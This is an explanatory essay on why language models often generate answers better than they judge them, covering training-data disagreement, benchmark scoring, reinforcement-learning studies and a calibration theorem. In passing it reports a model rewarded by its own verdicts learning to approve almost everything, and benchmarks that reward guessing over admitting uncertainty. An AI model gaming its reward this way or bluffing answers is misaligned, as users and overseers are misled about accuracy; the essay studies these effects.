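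Suppose 60% of authors in the training data call a tomato a fruit and 40% call it a vegetable. A model that matches these proportions will answer "fruit" 60% of the time. If asked in a separate conversation which it is, the model will again pick "fruit" 60% of the time. Its two answers will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even though nearly every author is consistent. If both questions come in the same conversation, the first answer is a clue to which kind of author to imitate, so the answers should agree more often.

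If this explanation is right, contradictions should cluster where authors disagree and be rarer when the prompt points to one author. Some of the best-known contradictions don't fit this pattern. ChatGPT answered that 7+8=15 and then rejected the answer, though hardly anyone disputes it. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the blueprints for a spaceship when the only relevant text was a story in its prompt. GPT-4's poor score on summaries with wrong details does fit the suggestion about style, but the cause of that score is unclear.

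Learning from many authors also can't be enough to make a model inconsistent. When Mancoridis and colleagues had models judge their own examples of concepts, GPT-4o often contradicted itself, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely did. All three learned from text by many authors, so either later training or the reasoning these two models do before answering must have removed most of the inconsistency.

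A related suggestion is that models generate well because they train on so much text. An average reader would need more than 32 years just to read Wikipedia, so a model's training data may already contain a solution that a person would have to work out. Generation should then outperform evaluation most on familiar problems. In *Hard2Verify*, models were worse at solving recent olympiad problems than at judging solutions to them, as this explanation predicts, but the study had no set of familiar problems for comparison.

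### What developers select for

West and colleagues' third explanation is economic. Most people find it harder to write an essay or draw a picture than to judge one, so customers value generation more. Developers may therefore keep the designs and training methods that improve generation and drop those that improve only understanding. Design can affect the balance between the two, as the separate pathways for reading and drawing images show.

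Developers rarely explain why they rejected a method, so this is hard to test directly, and the best evidence comes from benchmarks. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; the journal version of their 2025 paper) found that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors by declining to answer.

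The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer every question twice, judge whether the two answers were consistent, and decline to answer if they weren't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy because some of the discarded answers were right, so a developer who chose between systems by accuracy would reject the one that checks its answers.

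The order changed when the prompt stated a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs L, answering is worthwhile only when the chance c of being right satisfies

c − (1 − c)L > 0, or c > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Under these rules, every model scored higher with the check than when it answered directly, at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

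This is good evidence that benchmarks discourage developers from building models that act on their judgment, but weaker evidence that the models judge badly, since their judgments of consistency were good enough to help. The economic explanation also implies that developers will improve models' judgment once it becomes valuable, as some have done. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model whose developers alternated between training it to verify proofs and training it to write them, because rewarding correct final answers doesn't ensure sound proofs.

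### Rewarding answers but not verdicts

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on problems where an automatic check can tell whether the final answer is right. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0. The training then uses

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

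The reward doesn't depend on whether the model can tell a right solution from a wrong one, so a model might get better at solving problems without getting better at judging solutions. But if correct attempts often include a useful check, training also makes such checks more likely, and the model's judging could improve too.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. All the models then judged solutions written by a separate model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

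| Model size | Judging accuracy before | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging. Their results support this well for the two smaller models but less so for the largest, where training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. The problem might disappear in larger models, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The scores are also plain accuracy, so a model could gain or lose points just by accepting more or fewer solutions.

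More surprisingly, the models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the judge-trained models scored 21.7% against 20.2% at the smallest size, 29.5% against 28.5% at the middle size, and 38.4% against 38.9% at the largest. The largest judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as the solver-trained model of the same size.

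One likely reason that training models to judge solutions also improves their problem solving is that a model often has to solve a problem to judge a solution, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards correct solving. Learning to spot mistakes may help too. When researchers gave models partial solutions containing deliberate errors, those trained as judges recovered and reached the right answer more often.

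The choice of training data may also have contributed. To train models to judge, the researchers left out problems that every attempt got wrong and used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A model training to solve problems learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. The judge-trained models may therefore have had more useful examples.

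Other experiments suggest that models learn something from judging that they don't learn from ordinary training to solve problems. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained only to write contest programs levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.33. One that first learned to judge them reached about 0.38 with responses of similar length, and kept improving when the researchers allowed longer ones. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes training a model to revise its solutions using feedback from a separate judge. The model's first attempts, made before any feedback, improved by about 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Both results show that training to solve leaves room for improvement, but not that it harms judging.

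Training can directly damage a model's judgment when its reward comes from its own verdicts. The model can then raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that without safeguards the model can end up approving almost everything, after which its responses also get worse.

### Whether the kind of task matters

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different tasks. The model had already learned from worked examples. Each copy then judged its own responses, seeing either the final answer alone or the full reasoning as well. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

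| Reinforcement learning on | Judging final answers | Judging full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Using tools | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five mixed | 73.9 | 58.1 |

After training, the models scored higher at judging answers and mostly lower at judging reasoning. But each model judged its own responses, so training changed the responses being judged as well as the judge. After training on mathematics, one model's share of right answers on one competition rose from 56% to 78%. If the judging scores are plain accuracy, a judge that approved every answer would have gained 22 points. The model's score for judging final answers there rose by only 8, so the increase isn't clear evidence of better judgment.

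Training on tool use gives a fairer comparison because the model's success rate barely changed in mathematics (56.0% to 57.6%) and rose by at most 7 points on the other three benchmarks. Its judgment of full reasoning improved on all four. The researchers think the model learns to monitor its own work because tool use takes several steps and it must respond to the result of each one. If so, reinforcement learning can improve a model's judgment without rewarding its verdicts, as long as the task requires checking along the way.

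The most dramatic result came from the mixed training. That model followed instructions correctly 93.5% of the time on one benchmark, but its judging score there was only 27.5 when it could see its reasoning. Only 6.5% of the responses were wrong, so the main cause can't be the one the researchers suggest for such tasks, which is that a judge approves a good plan in the reasoning and overlooks a failure to carry it out. If the score is plain accuracy, the model must have rejected at least 70% of its own correct responses or failed to give a usable verdict on them. Its score rose to 80.5 when the reasoning was hidden, so most of the gap that training seems to have created between the model's generation and its judging depends on what the judge was shown.

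### Larger models

The evidence from larger models is less direct. Lu and colleagues compared models of up to 72 billion parameters with and without reasoning training. This training made models less useful as judges of their own answers but more useful as judges of answers from other model families. The second effect suggests that learning to solve problems also changes judgment. Training may improve judgment in general while also making a model miss the same errors when it judges its answers as when it writes them.

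Even in the strongest models, skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee good judgment of solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested frontier models on writing proofs and on judging proofs by other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored 40.0 on the harder set of proofs to write. As a judge, Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of about 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 78.1% and rejected 70.6%, for about 74%. GPT-5.5 was the best at both writing and judging, with a balanced accuracy of 76%. Because companies don't disclose exactly how they train these models, we can't tell from this comparison whether rewards for solving caused Opus 4.8's leniency.

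*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on open-ended writing using judgments between pairs of responses. The trained models beat their original versions in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. The paper explains this by proposing that judging is easier than writing, and that the advantage grows with model size. Larger models may instead learn more from any useful reward, but the result gives no sign that writing ability increasingly exceeds judging ability as models grow.

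None of these studies used a much larger model to repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison of how well a model judges before and after it is trained to solve problems. The fourth explanation therefore remains best supported for small models.

### A proof that points the other way

The theorem by Kalai and colleagues uses a model's probabilities as a classifier, and its full version covers responses to prompts. For each prompt c, let V_c be the set of valid responses and E_c the set of errors. The classifier counts a response r as valid if the model's probability p̂(r | c) is greater than 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors for any prompt. Half of the test responses come from the training distribution p, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E_c.

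The theorem covers any base model p̂ and any training distribution without errors, so that p(V) = 1:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − (max|V_c| / min|E_c|) − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv is the rate at which the classifier misjudges responses ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of prompt-response pairs above the threshold. It measures how far the model's total probability on those pairs is from the correct total.

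To see why this is true, write K for min|E_c| and k for max|V_c|.

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's only mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each makes up at most 1/(2K) of the test for its prompt, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/K. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
2. Below the threshold, the only mistakes are valid responses that the classifier rejects. Valid responses make up half the test, so twice this rate equals the share of training responses below the threshold. Call that share q.
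3. The model's own responses fall below the threshold at a rate of at least q − δ. At most k/K of its responses can be both valid and below the threshold, since each prompt has at most k valid responses and each has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest, at least q − δ − k/K, are errors.
4. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Each probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. If the true date is the only valid response, δ is zero and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

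The theorem also has a direct bearing on the within-model reversal. Because half the test is valid, 1 − err_iiv is the classifier's balanced accuracy, b. If a is the share of the model's own responses that are valid, the theorem becomes

2b − 1 ≥ a − k/K − δ

The left side is balanced accuracy corrected for guessing. Apart from two terms that are usually small after pretraining, this corrected classification score must be at least as high as the generation score. A well-calibrated base model therefore can't score much higher on generation than on classification in this test.

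Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining keeps δ small. If every probability above the threshold is multiplied by the same factor and the distribution is rescaled to sum to 1, the loss changes at a rate of δ as the factor moves away from 1. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, so training should already have made it.

### How a model can satisfy the theorem and still judge badly

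The guarantee weakens after pretraining because reinforcement learning doesn't minimise the same loss. OpenAI's own results show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so after it. If δ grew to 0.2, the theorem would allow generation to lead evaluation by 20 points. Most experiments that report a reversal used models that had been through such training.

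The theorem also doesn't cover the verdicts a model states. If someone asks "Is this date correct?", the model's "Yes" is a response to a new prompt, and it needn't match the probability the model assigned to the date.

Good calibration doesn't require a match either, because δ is an average over all prompts. If questions about correctness make up one prompt in 10,000, answering all of them wrongly could change δ by at most 0.0001. Verdicts have little effect on the training loss for the same reason. Applying the theorem to the verdicts themselves doesn't help, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so K is 1 and the lower bound on errors is roughly zero or less. The theorem also sets only a minimum error rate, so it can't guarantee that verdicts are right.

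The choice of wrong answers matters even without any stated verdict. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 60% and one particular wrong date 40%. It generates the right date 60% of the time. The same probabilities can produce very different evaluation scores:

| Test | Result | Score corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, with random wrong dates | Accepts the right date and 1 of 364 wrong dates | 99.7% |
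| Accept or reject, with the model's own wrong date | Accepts both | 0% |
| Choose the more probable of those two dates | Always picks the right one | 100% |

The theorem covers only the first test. The second shows how a model could judge random errors well but its own very poorly, since its frequent mistakes are the ones to which it assigns a high probability. This may help explain why models are lenient with their own work, although a model's verdict on an answer often disagrees with the probability it assigns to that answer.

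If models judge badly mainly because they have had little practice giving verdicts, training on verdicts should help most where their verdicts are worst. Chen and colleagues' results fit this. The smallest model gained 16.7 points from this training, and the largest, which started 19 points higher, gained 5.0. But the smallest still reached only 62.3%. The training also affected how the models solved problems, so it probably did more than teach them to express judgments already implicit in their probabilities.
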